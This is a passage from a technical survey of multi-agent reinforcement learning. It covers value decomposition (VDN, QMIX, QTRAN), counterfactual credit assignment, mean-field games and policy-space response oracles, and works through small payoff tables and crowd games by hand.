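The actions a′ come from the agents' policies (in practice, slowly updated copies of them), so the value of a state changes as the other agents learn to act differently in it.

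After deployment, the robots act without the critic. A robot whose partner always lifted during training has learned to lift. If its next partner comes from a team that learned to wait, the pair loses 16. Lowe and colleagues worried about this problem mainly in competitive settings, where an agent can overfit to its opponents' habits. To reduce it, they train several sub-policies for each agent and pick one at random for each episode. This exposes agents to more variety, but only to the kinds of partner that the same training process produces.

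MADDPG has a separate critic for each agent, so it can also train agents with different rewards. However, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games* that policy gradients can end up in cycles when rewards differ.

### Splitting the team's value into individual values

With discrete actions, a critic over joint actions leaves a search problem, because there are too many joint actions to compare and no agent can search them alone without the others' observations. Value decomposition builds the team's value out of individual ones so that the search becomes unnecessary. The earliest deep version, VDN (value decomposition networks), uses a sum:

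Q_tot(a) = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Each agent assigns a value to each of its actions, and only the sum of the chosen actions' values is trained against the team reward. The sum is highest when every agent picks its own highest-valued action, so ten agents with five actions each compare only 50 values in total. Practical systems use each agent's history of observations and actions in place of its latest observation oᵢ.

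Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the general requirement individual-global-max:

argmaxₐ Q_tot(a) = ( argmax Q₁, …, argmax Qₙ )

In words, the individually best actions must together form the best joint action. A sum satisfies this condition, but so does any function that never falls when an individual value rises. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learns such a function:

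Q_tot = f_s(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f_s/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

A small mixing network computes f_s. Its weights must not be negative, so a second network produces them from the full state s and takes their absolute values. This keeps f_s monotonic in the individual values but lets it depend on the state in any way, for example by giving more weight to a robot that is close to the pallet.

QMIX's extra flexibility can change which actions the agents choose. In one of Rashid and colleagues' tests, the first agent chooses which of two games both agents will play. One always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if both agents then choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of separate values for each agent can reproduce the second game's rewards. VDN, which uses such a sum, estimated that game's best outcome at about 6.5 and chose the certain 7, while QMIX learned the correct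 values and obtained 8.

Designers can discard the mixing network after training. The resulting joint action is optimal only for the learned Q_tot, although *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) describes it as still optimal. The same limit applies to *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), which uses the construction for teams of language-model agents.

### A payoff table that monotonic mixing gets wrong

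Monotonic mixing requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever the others do. The pallet table breaks this rule because A should lift if B lifts, but not otherwise. QMIX can therefore only approximate the table. Suppose training weights all nine joint actions equally and minimises the total squared error.

If both robots rank Lift highest, the mixture can't give "one lifts" a lower value than "neither lifts". Its best fit is then 8 for lifting together and −8 for each of the other eight joint actions. Each of those eight values is off by 8, so the total squared error is 8 × 64 = 512.

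If both robots rank Lift lowest, the constraint instead prevents lifting together from being worth more than lifting alone. The best fit gives −11.2 to all five joint actions in which anyone lifts and the correct 0 to the other four. Its error, 19.2² + 4 × 4.8² = 460.8, is the lowest of any ranking, so exact minimisation produces this fit. Each robot then waits or tidies, and the team earns 0 instead of 8.

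With a penalty of −16, even perfect training fails, but with −12, QMIX failed because training stopped at a second-best fit. Son and colleagues used the same table with −12 and trained on random joint actions for 20,000 steps, and both QMIX and VDN ended up with a joint action worth 0. A monotonic fit that gives 8 to the best joint action and −6 to every other has an error of 288 on that table. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents a different fit as the best, one that picks the wrong joint action and has an error of 400. The values that Son and colleagues' QMIX learned, about −8 wherever either agent chose the risky action and 0 elsewhere, have an error of about 320.

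QMIX can still lead a team to the right choice when it can't represent the team's payoff table. Suppose a team of two vehicles earns 1 when exactly one of them goes and 0 otherwise. The best monotonic fits assign 1 to one of the two successful joint actions and 1/3 to each of the other three joint actions. The vehicles undervalue the other successful joint action but still coordinate.

*Weighted QMIX* gives less weight to errors on joint actions other than the best one. In the pallet game, halving that weight gives an error of 256 for the fit in which the robots lift and 384 for the fit in which they avoid lifting, so they lift. Setting the weights requires knowing which joint action is best, so the practical version trains a second, unrestricted critic to estimate them. QTRAN also trains an unrestricted joint value. It then fits a sum that equals this value at the agents' chosen joint action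 and is at least as high everywhere else. QTRAN solved Son and colleagues' table, but Rashid and colleagues found that it performed poorly in more complex environments.

### Credit for one agent's action

A shared reward gives an agent little information about its own contribution. If nine robots do well and the tenth drops a box, all ten receive a good reward. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) defines the multi-agent credit assignment problem as the task of deducing each agent's contribution from the team reward.

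VDN solves a version of this implicitly. Wang and colleagues prove that, when agents explore independently, fitting the sum gives agent i the value

Qᵢ(aᵢ) = (average target when i takes aᵢ) − ((n − 1)/n) × (average target overall)

plus a term that does not depend on the action. In the pallet game with random exploration, the first average is (8 − 16 − 16)/3 = −8 for Lift and −16/3, or about −5.3, for Wait. VDN therefore avoids lifting, because it averages over what the partner happens to do. If the partner lifted in more than 40% of trials, Lift would come out ahead. Wang and colleagues also show that this kind of learning can diverge, and that collecting data with the current policies makes it more stable near an optimal solution.

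COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues introduced, makes the comparison explicit. A single critic estimates Q(s, a) for the team, and each agent's policy learns from the advantage

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | oᵢ) Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ))

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions aᵢ′. It is what the team would have earned on average if agent i had drawn its action again while everyone else did the same as before. Suppose A lifts half the time and both robots have just lifted. Drawing again would yield 8 or −16 with equal probability, an average of −4, so A's credit is 12. If A lifts while B waits, the average is −8 and A's credit is also −8.

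This baseline removes noise from the other agents' contributions without changing the average direction of learning. Here A moves towards lifting if 12p − 8(1 − p) is positive, where p is the probability that B lifts, so p must again be above 40%. If both agents start out lifting less often than that, better credit assignment alone will not teach them to lift together.

### Clipped updates and shared parameters

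MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) dispenses with individual credit. Its critic estimates only the value V(s) of the full state, and in the usual shared-reward version every agent learns from the same advantage Â, which measures how much better the team did than V(s) predicted. Each policy maximises the average of

min( ρᵢ Â, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where ρᵢ is the new probability of agent i's action divided by its probability when the data were collected. With ε = 0.2, an agent gains nothing by raising the probability of a successful action from 50% to above 60% in one round of updates. This also slows the change that its teammates have to adapt to. The limit applies to each agent separately, however. If ten agents each raise their probability by 20%, the joint action becomes about six times as likely.

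Implementations of MAPPO and QMIX often use one network for all agents. This practice, called parameter sharing, is also common for simulated cars. Ten robots sharing a network provide ten times as much experience for the same weights, and adding an eleventh requires no new network. The drawback, as Fu and colleagues proved, is that agents with a shared policy and identical observations can choose different actions only by chance. Rashid and colleagues add each agent's identity number to its observation so one network can represent several roles.

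### Messages between neighbours

VDN and QMIX give each agent a value for its own actions alone. A coordination graph also has values for pairs of agents that directly affect each other:

Q(a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The second sum runs over the links in the graph. One link represents the pallet table exactly. Ten robots in a row with five actions each have nine links, which need 9 × 25 = 225 pair values, while a table of every joint action would need almost ten million values.

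To find the best joint action, neighbours exchange messages. In the max-plus algorithm, agent i sends neighbour j one number for each of j's actions:

mᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ uᵢ(aᵢ) + qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σₖ mₖᵢ(aᵢ) ]

where k runs over i's other neighbours. Each number is the best that agent i's side of the graph can achieve if j takes that action. At the pallet, B's message to A is 8 for Lift and 0 for Wait or Tidy, so A lifts. VDN's average over B's actions has become a maximum, which B can promise because it will choose its action after the messages.

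If the graph has no loops, the messages stop changing once they have crossed it, and the answer is exact. If it has loops, the answer is approximate and the messages may not settle. Variable elimination, which Huh and Mohapatra list as an alternative, removes agents one at a time and stays exact, but its tables can grow quickly in densely connected graphs. Someone usually has to specify the links in advance, although newer methods learn them. The agents must also communicate while acting, so they no longer act alone.

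### Why distance helps

Physical space often limits which agents affect one another. Qu, Wierman and Li used this to prove a guarantee for agents on a network. In their model, each agent's next state depends on its own current state and action and on the current states of its immediate neighbours. Its reward and policy depend only on its own state and action, and the team maximises the average of the individual rewards.

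Their decay condition concerns agents more than κ links away from agent i. However the states and actions of those distant agents change, agent i's value Qᵢ must change by at most

c ρ^(κ+1), for some constants c and ρ < 1

Discounting alone satisfies the condition. A disturbance κ + 1 links away takes at least κ + 1 steps to reach agent i, and by then discounting has multiplied its effect by γ^(κ+1). If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, the condition therefore holds with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ).

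A critic for agent i can then ignore everyone beyond κ links, with an error of at most cρ^(κ+1). The resulting error in agent i's policy gradient is at most

c L ρ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ)

where L limits how sharply the logarithm of its action probabilities responds to its parameters. In a row of 100 robots with four states and five actions each, a full table would have 20¹⁰⁰ entries. A critic that covers two links in each direction has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, and that number stays the same if the row grows to 1,000 robots. On a square grid, two links already take in 13 robots, so a table is too large and a neural network has to replace it.

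With γ = 0.9, discounting guarantees a critic error below 1% of the largest possible value only at a radius of 43 links. If influence halved with every link, a radius of six would be enough. The method is therefore most useful where interactions fade with distance, as they may among robots in separate aisles. It is less useful where one blocked junction stops a whole warehouse, or where every robot depends on one dispatcher, which would make them all near neighbours.

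The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the gradient. Learning therefore approaches a point that small changes can't improve much, but a team at that point may still never lift. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much the team loses by having each agent see only its own state.

### Independent and centralised learning on benchmarks

For several years the main test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each unit in a simulated battle is a separate agent with a limited view. In 2020, Rashid and colleagues compared methods on 14 scenarios with 2 to 27 agents, and QMIX had the highest win rate overall. Independent Q-learning, which uses no central information, clearly beat COMA, which has a central critic. Rashid and colleagues say this is because Q-learning, unlike COMA, can reuse old data. Later that year, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that independent agents trained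 with proximal policy optimisation could match or beat joint methods on the same benchmark. The choice of learning algorithm can evidently matter as much as the centralised critic.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Ellis and colleagues showed that policies with almost no information beyond the time step could win a fair share of battles in many scenarios, and they proposed a more random version of the benchmark. The benchmark also suits QMIX because, as Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, one unit's action at one step has little effect on a battle, so the conflict in the pallet table rarely arises.

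Tao and colleagues tested eight predators that had to capture prey in groups of at least two. When lone attempts carried no penalty, all the methods did well. As the penalty rose to 5, predators trained with existing methods learned not to attempt captures and earned about 0. Tao and colleagues' method repeats the decomposition in rounds. After each round, it subtracts the value of the joint action just found and replaces negative results with zero. In the pallet example, if the first round settles on waiting, the values in the second round are 8 for lifting together and 0 for every other joint action, which monotonic mixing can represent without error.

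This method performed best at every penalty level. It also reliably found the best joint action in random games with three agents and five actions each, where only 5 of the 125 joint actions had a positive payoff. With five agents and eight actions each, it often failed to find the 8 joint actions out of 32,768 that had a positive payoff, though it still did better than the other methods. Its advantage was smaller in StarCraft, where it came within 0.05 of the best final win rate in six scenarios, compared with three for QMIX. Each agent's network uses the whole team's proposed actions from the previous round, and a joint critic determines when the rounds end. Unlike QMIX agents, these agents therefore need communication or a central computer while acting.

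Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, removed QMIX's restriction on the weights. In a game with payoffs of 12, −12 and 0, ordinary QMIX chose a joint action worth 0 even when the agents mostly took their preferred actions during training, while the unrestricted version chose one worth 12. The unrestricted version also won more often than QMIX on three StarCraft maps with three, six and eight agents, and did better on three simulated football tasks. In those larger tests it also had different training targets and a bonus for visiting new states, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the restriction.

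Hu and colleagues' theoretical explanation does not hold as stated. They claim that a zero-error solution is an unstable saddle point of the training loss if the agents' individual choices miss the best joint action. But that loss is a weighted sum of squares and is never negative, so any point where it is zero is a minimum, not a saddle point. The experiments may have succeeded for some other reason, such as how the networks were initialised or how the agents explored.

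Neither of these recent papers includes independent learners in its main comparisons, so they provide little evidence of how much a team gains from centralised training. They do provide good evidence that the form of a centralised value function matters when coordination mistakes are heavily penalised.

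## Treating a large population as an average: mean-field games

Mean-field games suit populations in which every agent affects every other a little, whereas neighbourhood methods help when only a few others strongly affect each agent. A driver choosing a route, for example, usually cares how many cars are on it rather than which ones. With thousands of similar drivers, the share on each route is fairly predictable, so a driver can respond to that share rather than to individual cars. Huang, Malhamé and Caines published the idea in 2006, and Lasry and Lions in 2007.

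The description of the other agents then stays the same size however many there are. For example, describing how a crowd is distributed over five places takes five numbers, whether the crowd has a hundred members or a million.

### Best response and population flow

The basic model assumes that agents are interchangeable. They have the same states, actions and rewards, and each agent's reward r(x, a, μ) and transition probabilities P(x′ | x, a, μ) depend on the others only through μ, the share of the population in each state. If everyone uses policy π, the shares one step later are

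μₕ₊₁(x′) = Σₓ Σₐ μₕ(x) πₕ(a | x) P(x′ | x, a, μₕ)

The sequence μ₀, μ₁, … is the population flow. A single agent among very many has a negligible effect on it. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* that an agent facing a fixed flow therefore has an ordinary single-agent problem. They also prove that the current distribution isn't enough to determine the value of an action. Two populations that look alike now may crowd different places later, so the agent has to anticipate the whole flow.

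A mean-field equilibrium is a policy π and a flow μ such that π is a best response to μ, and μ is the flow that results when everyone uses π. It is a fixed point of a loop that computes a best response to a flow and then the flow that this response creates. Exploitability is the amount one agent could gain by switching policy while the flow stays the same.

### A crowd on five cells

Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, use a "beach bar" game as a standard test, and a smaller version is easy to work by hand. Five cells lie in a line, with a bar in the middle cell, cell 0. A fifth of the population starts in each cell. Each agent stays or moves one cell, and then pays

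cost = distance from the bar + 10 × share of the population in its cell

Suppose the first guess is that nobody moves. The cost is then 2 at the bar, 3 in the cells beside it and 4 in the outer cells, so everyone's best response is to step towards the bar, or stay if already there. This puts 60% of the population at the bar, where the cost rises to 6.

In the second iteration, the agents start again from the even spread and respond to this new flow. Those who start at the bar leave it, half in each direction. Those who start beside it step outwards, and those in the outer cells stay, which leaves the bar empty.

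| | Each outer cell | Each cell beside the bar | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 20% (cost 4) | 20% (cost 3) | 20% (cost 2) |
| After iteration 1 | 0% (cost 2) | 20% (cost 3) | 60% (cost 6) |
| After iteration 2 | 40% (cost 6) | 10% (cost 2) | 0% (cost 0) |
| Equilibrium | 12% (cost 3.2) | 22% (cost 3.2) | 32% (cost 3.2) |

A third iteration sends everyone back towards the bar and reproduces the result of the first, so the loop alternates forever. At the equilibrium, agents in the outer cells step inwards with probability 0.4, those beside the bar do so with probability 0.3, and those at the bar stay. Agents then do equally well in every cell, and none can gain by acting differently.

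### Mean-field control

If the population is a team, the problem becomes mean-field control. The designer looks for the policy with the best average result, accounting for how the flow changes when everyone's policy changes. In a mean-field game, each agent instead optimises against a flow it treats as fixed.

On the five cells, the best policy for the team puts 26% of agents at the bar, 21% in each cell beside it and 16% in each outer cell. Its average cost is 3.13. The equilibrium's average cost is 3.2, the same as if nobody had moved. As in Braess's network, selfish agents ignore the extra cost they impose on others.

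A central planner can treat the team's problem as one large Markov decision process, in which the state is the distribution of the population and the action is a rule for all its members. The planner is then the only decision-maker, but the state now consists of the share of agents in each possible individual state. These shares are continuous, and there are many of them if an agent can be in many states.

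### How many agents are enough

In a finite population the shares fluctuate. If 100 agents play the equilibrium policy, starting with 20 in each cell, the share at the bar has a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. With 10,000 agents it is about 0.29. These fluctuations shrink as 1/√N, the same rate as in the main approximation result.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, assume that rewards and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to a change in μ. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the population's movement can magnify a difference between two distributions. If N agents all use the mean-field equilibrium policy in a game of H steps, none of them can gain more than a constant times

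H² (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) / √N

by deviating. The mean-field equilibrium is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium of the N-agent game, and quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound. Some games do better. On the five cells the cost is linear in the shares, so upward and downward fluctuations cancel on average. With 100 agents, the most that anyone can gain is about 0.012 on a cost of about 3.2, and this gain shrinks as 1/N.

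If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the game, and Yardim and colleagues show that the error can grow this fast in some games. In their example, the mean-field solution predicts an even split between left and right at every second step. Agents' movement depends so strongly on the share of agents on each side that a chance surplus on one side grows about fivefold every two steps. With a million agents, the initial surplus is around 0.1%, so the whole population could end up on one side within about ten steps. Unless the number of agents is at least on the order of 2^H, an agent's possible gain from deviating is proportional to H.

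Discounted games that run forever can be worse still. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worst-case error falls no faster than about N^(−0.0145), so halving it would take roughly 2⁶⁹ times as many agents.

This problem disappears if the crowd affects rewards but not movement, because L is then at most 1. The bound still grows with the length of the game, but only as H³. A road where speed falls gradually with traffic may also avoid the problem, but a junction that jams abruptly at capacity is closer to the bad example.

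In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) trained a generative model on recorded behaviour to plan for whole populations, and tested it on a one-shot game, a game with changing states and a battle between two teams. They prove that the resulting policy is an approximate mean-field equilibrium, with the same 1/√N rate. Their bound on the reward lost to the mean-field approximation grows as the square of the number of steps. In the tests, the error grew roughly quadratically rather than exponentially, with a measured exponent between 1.86 and 2.11. Errors from imperfect training or unrepresentative data don't shrink as the population grows.

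### Algorithms that damp the cycle

The alternation between a full and an empty bar is typical of plain fixed-point iteration. Cui (2024) proves in *Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean Field Games* that when states and actions are finite and best responses come from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, the two-step loop is not a contraction unless it gives the same result for every flow. Except in that case, the standard argument for convergence, that each round shrinks the distance between any two starting points, fails because a tiny change in the flow can switch the best response of everyone in a cell at once.

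Cui illustrates the problem with agents who go left or right and receive a penalty proportional to the number who made the same choice. In the version used here, the penalty for the same number of agents is twice as large on the right, so two thirds of the agents go left at equilibrium. The remedies below differ in how they make the change from one best response to the next more gradual. The table gives the percentage going left at each iteration, starting from an even split.

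| Method | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Alternates |
| Fictitious play | 50 | 75 | 50 | 63 | 70 | 67 |
| Online mirror descent | 50 | 62 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| Entropy regularisation | 50 | 62 | 53 | 60 | 55 | 57 |

**Fictitious play** computes a best response to the average of all flows so far. The k-th response gets a weight of 1/(k + 1), so each response moves the average less than the previous one. The responses keep jumping between all left and all right, and only the average settles. To use the result, agents need a policy that reproduces the averaged flow.

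**Online mirror descent** adds up action values instead of averaging flows. If Qⱼ(x, a) is the value of action a in state x against the j-th flow, the next policy is

π(a | x) ∝ exp( η Σⱼ Qⱼ(x, a) )

This applies the weighting rule of the no-regret methods in every state. The table uses η = 1, and here the current policy itself converges.

**Entropy regularisation** uses only the latest values but divides them by a temperature τ, so that π(a | x) ∝ exp(Q(x, a)/τ). Agents then respond smoothly to a change in the flow. At τ = 1, the iteration converges to 57% on the left, which differs from the true equilibrium because agents still sometimes take the worse option. Lower temperatures reduce this bias, but below about 0.73 the iteration cycles again. Cui proves that sufficiently high temperatures guarantee convergence in general and that the error vanishes as the temperature falls to zero, but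 a temperature high enough to guarantee convergence may be too high to make the error small. In a simulated epidemic, Cui's iteration cycled at a temperature of 0.060.

For large state spaces, researchers replace the exact best response with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Magnino and colleagues used two standard deep-learning algorithms to approximate best responses in fictitious play on the beach bar game. Both ended with exploitability similar to that of exact best responses, though they converged differently. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends mirror descent to networks that receive the current distribution as an input, so a policy can respond to the actual distribution instead of relying on one predicted flow.

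The population distribution can be too large an input. Makkar and colleagues built a routing game with 400 combinations of trip and route, in which travel times depended only on the traffic on 56 road links. They trained a neural network to summarize the population compactly, without giving it information about the links. It predicted rewards better than networks of the same size that did not fully exploit this structure, and its policies were closer to equilibrium than theirs. With enough data, it came close to matching a model that had access to the true distribution.

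### Crowd aversion and monotonicity

Most convergence proofs for fictitious play and mirror descent rely on a condition due to Lasry and Lions. Suppose the reward splits into a part that depends on the agent's own state and action and a part g(x, μ) that depends on the crowd. The game is monotone if, for any two distributions μ and ν,

Σₓ [ g(x, μ) − g(x, ν) ] [ μ(x) − ν(x) ] ≤ 0

Roughly, the reward should be lower where the population is denser under μ than under ν. On the five cells, g is −10 μ(x), so the sum is −10 Σ (μ(x) − ν(x))², which is negative whenever the distributions differ. Strict monotonicity of this kind ensures a unique equilibrium. If the crowd also doesn't affect movement, continuous-time versions of both algorithms converge to equilibrium, with exploitability falling in proportion to 1/time.

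The condition fails if agents prefer crowded places. In another test by Magnino and colleagues, a line of cells has two bars and the reward rises with density. There are two equilibria, one with everyone at the left bar and one with everyone at the right. Mirror descent found one and a different algorithm found the other, both with low exploitability, so we can't use low exploitability to predict where the crowd will go.

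Mirror descent has a weaker guarantee without monotonicity. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves that the algorithm's average regret falls in proportion to 1/time, so the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Magnino and colleagues found that mirror descent often did well on hand-made games but needed careful tuning. On randomly generated games with 25 states, its final exploitability averaged about 1.4, compared with less than 0.003 for fictitious play. Plain iteration kept exploitability below 0.001 on these games, so it does not always cycle when its update is not a contraction. Fictitious play also converged in some non-monotone games, where no theorem guarantees convergence. In Cui's tests, however, fictitious play reached the exact equilibrium only in the left–right game, and entropy regularisation improved its results on the others.

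Monotonicity also does not cover games in which crowds block movement. Magnino and colleagues simulated agents trying to cross a five-by-five grid, where a move into a crowded cell was likely to fail, and found an equilibrium in which every agent stood still.

### Mean-field Q-learning

A method with a similar name makes a different approximation. Mean-field Q-learning, which Yaodong Yang and others introduced in 2018, is for a finite group in which each agent j learns its own values. It replaces the full joint action with the average action āʲ of j's neighbours:

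Qʲ(s, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ)

This method averages the neighbours' actions, whereas a mean-field game uses the distribution of agents' positions. Averaging can be a poor approximation in small groups. Suppose a car has one neighbour in front and one behind. If the front car brakes and the rear car accelerates, the average action is the same as if they did the reverse, but the danger is very different.

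Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, points out another weakness, which is that the average action is undefined if some agents don't act at a given moment because they are in transit or waiting in a queue. The distribution over states always exists, so Yang bases the values on that instead. In simulation, 100 agents chose among five resources that became less valuable with crowding. Agents trained this way earned between 1.11 and 1.16 on average, whether they chose one at a time, in batches or all at once. Agents that took the best resource at that moment earned 1.11 when they chose one at a time, but only 0.5 when they chose simultaneously, because they all picked the same one.

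Yang also measured how closely the infinite-population model predicted the shares. The prediction error fell from 0.019 with 50 agents to 0.003 with 2,000, almost exactly in proportion to 1/√N. Yang did not measure exploitability directly.

### Types, networks and collisions

Agents in real populations are rarely identical. If there are a few large groups, such as cars and trucks, the model can keep a separate distribution for each, as *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021) does. Separate distributions don't help with a single influential agent, such as a dispatcher or a traffic authority, because its actions don't average out. "Major–minor" models treat such agents individually and average only the rest.

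Agents may also respond to different parts of the population. Cui handles this with a graphon, a function W(α, β) that gives the density of links between agents at positions α and β on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent at α then responds to its own neighbourhood average,

∫ W(α, β) μ^β dβ

where μ^β is the distribution of states among agents at position β. Basic graphon models require dense networks, in which an agent's number of neighbours grows with the population. A robot on a warehouse grid has at most four adjacent cells however large the warehouse is, so one neighbour can be a quarter or more of its surroundings. Related models called graphexes cover some sparser networks, but not this kind of grid, where nobody has many neighbours.

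Collisions are a harder problem, because they happen between particular agents. Ten robots in a region of 100 cells have an average density of one per ten cells. If each robot is in a random cell, the chance that at least two share a cell is about 37%. If they keep apart, the chance is zero at the same density. Mean-field control can therefore set roughly how many agents should go where, but a separate method has to keep them apart. Cui applies mean-field control to drone swarms and adds such a method, which makes the drones deviate from the planned flow.

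### Computational hardness and anonymous games

Replacing many agents with a distribution doesn't always make an equilibrium easy to find. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete in general, even if the crowd doesn't affect how agents move and rewards are linear in the distribution. In stationary games, where the distribution has to stay constant over time, even finding a stable distribution for a given policy can be PPAD-complete. Monotonicity or a contraction condition is needed to rule out these cases.

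Anonymous games keep the population finite. Each of n players cares only about how many others choose each strategy, but players may have different payoffs, like commuters who value their time differently. The game is played once, with payoffs between 0 and 1. For any fixed number of strategies and any fixed a below 1, known algorithms find an equilibrium with error n^(−a) in polynomial time.

In October 2026, Liu showed that this stops at an error of 1/n. With just three strategies, every deterministic algorithm then needs

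n^(log^(1−o(1)) n)

steps if ETH for PPAD holds, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. This is faster growth than any polynomial. Existing algorithms achieve 1/n in quasi-polynomial time, so the lower bound is close to the best possible.

An error of 1/√n, the usual mean-field rate, is well inside the easy range. This is consistent with the hardness results of Yardim and colleagues because their difficult games grow by adding states or actions, while Liu's have three strategies and grow only by adding players. Liu's games also allow a commuter's payoff to jump from 0 to 1 when one more person takes the same road. The smoothness conditions behind the mean-field bound exclude such jumps.

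## Training against a growing set of strategies

Mean-field methods are for large numbers of similar agents, but even a single opponent may have many different strategies. An agent that trains only against the latest copy of itself faces these strategies one at a time, and in some games it can keep beating that copy without becoming any harder to beat. The usual remedy is to store old policies and train each new one against a mixture of them.

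### Why beating the latest copy may not be progress

Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock. A copy trained to beat it plays paper, the next copy plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each copy wins every game against its predecessor. But if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, two identical copies facing each other could each gain 1 by switching, so exploitability, the sum of these gains, is 2 at every stage.

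Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain that self-play relies on the game being transitive. In a transitive game, every policy v has a rating f(v), and its payoff against policy w is

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

A policy that beats the latest copy must then have a higher rating, so it also does better against every other policy. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. It is a cyclic game, in which each policy's wins and losses cancel out across all possible opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in a broad class of symmetric zero-sum games can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

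In a game that combines skill with a rock-paper-scissors cycle, self-play may work at first and then stall. Suppose a win in the cycle is worth 1, and each new copy gains d in skill and moves one step around the cycle. The new copy beats the previous one by 1 + d. Against the copy before that, it has 2d more skill but the losing move, so its payoff is 2d − 1. Early in training, with d = 0.8, it beats both. Once progress slows to d = 0.2, it still beats the previous copy by 1.2 but loses to the older one by 0.6.

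Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, compare games such as Go and StarCraft to spinning tops, where height represents strength and width represents the number of cycles at that strength. A wider top needs a larger set of training opponents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) looked for the same structure in real chess data and found many cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700. It suggests these cycles may be one reason human players get stuck there.

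### Fictitious play and double oracle

Fictitious play trains each new policy against a uniform mixture of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. Researchers also use the method for mean-field games. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first policy is rock and ties between paper and scissors go to scissors, the next four policies are paper, paper, scissors and scissors. As they are added, the exploitability of the mixture falls from 2 to 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4. Progress is slow because fictitious play can give a policy more weight only by learning it again.

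The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, computes the weights instead. It finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to the stored strategies, then adds each player's best response to it from the full game. If no best response improves on the equilibrium, it is also an equilibrium of the full game. This must eventually happen in a finite game, although the algorithm may have to store every strategy first.

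### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Double oracle needs exact payoffs and exact best responses, which are unavailable for something like a driving simulator. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced both with estimates. Their method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), starts with one policy per role, usually one that acts at random, and repeats four steps:

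1. Run simulated episodes for every combination of stored policies, one per role, and record the average returns in a payoff table.
2. Treat each stored policy as a single action and solve the table for a mixture σᵢ for each role i.
3. For each role, train a new policy πᵢ by reinforcement learning to maximise uᵢ(πᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), its expected return when the other roles draw their policies from their mixtures.
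4. Add the new policies to the stored sets.

The other roles don't learn during step 3, so the learner's environment is stationary. The learner doesn't know which stored policies its co-players drew for the episode, but if it has memory, it can work this out from their behaviour. For example, a vehicle approaching the one-lane bridge could watch whether the other vehicle brakes early and respond accordingly.

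In rock-paper-scissors, with a Nash equilibrium as the mixture in step 2, PSRO takes three rounds:

| Round | Stored policies | Equilibrium among them | Exploitability | Best response added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 2 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | 2 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | None |

Exploitability doesn't improve until the last round. In other games, it can even rise until then, according to *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024). The stored set had improved by round 2, but the equilibrium was not its least exploitable mix. Playing rock a third of the time and paper otherwise would have lowered exploitability to 0.67.

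### Which mixture to train against

Step 2 can use any rule for weighting the stored policies. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives a form of self-play, equal weights give fictitious play, and a Nash equilibrium gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues worried that a Nash equilibrium of the small game gives many stored policies no weight, so new policies never learn to deal with them. Their alternative gives every stored policy at least a small probability.

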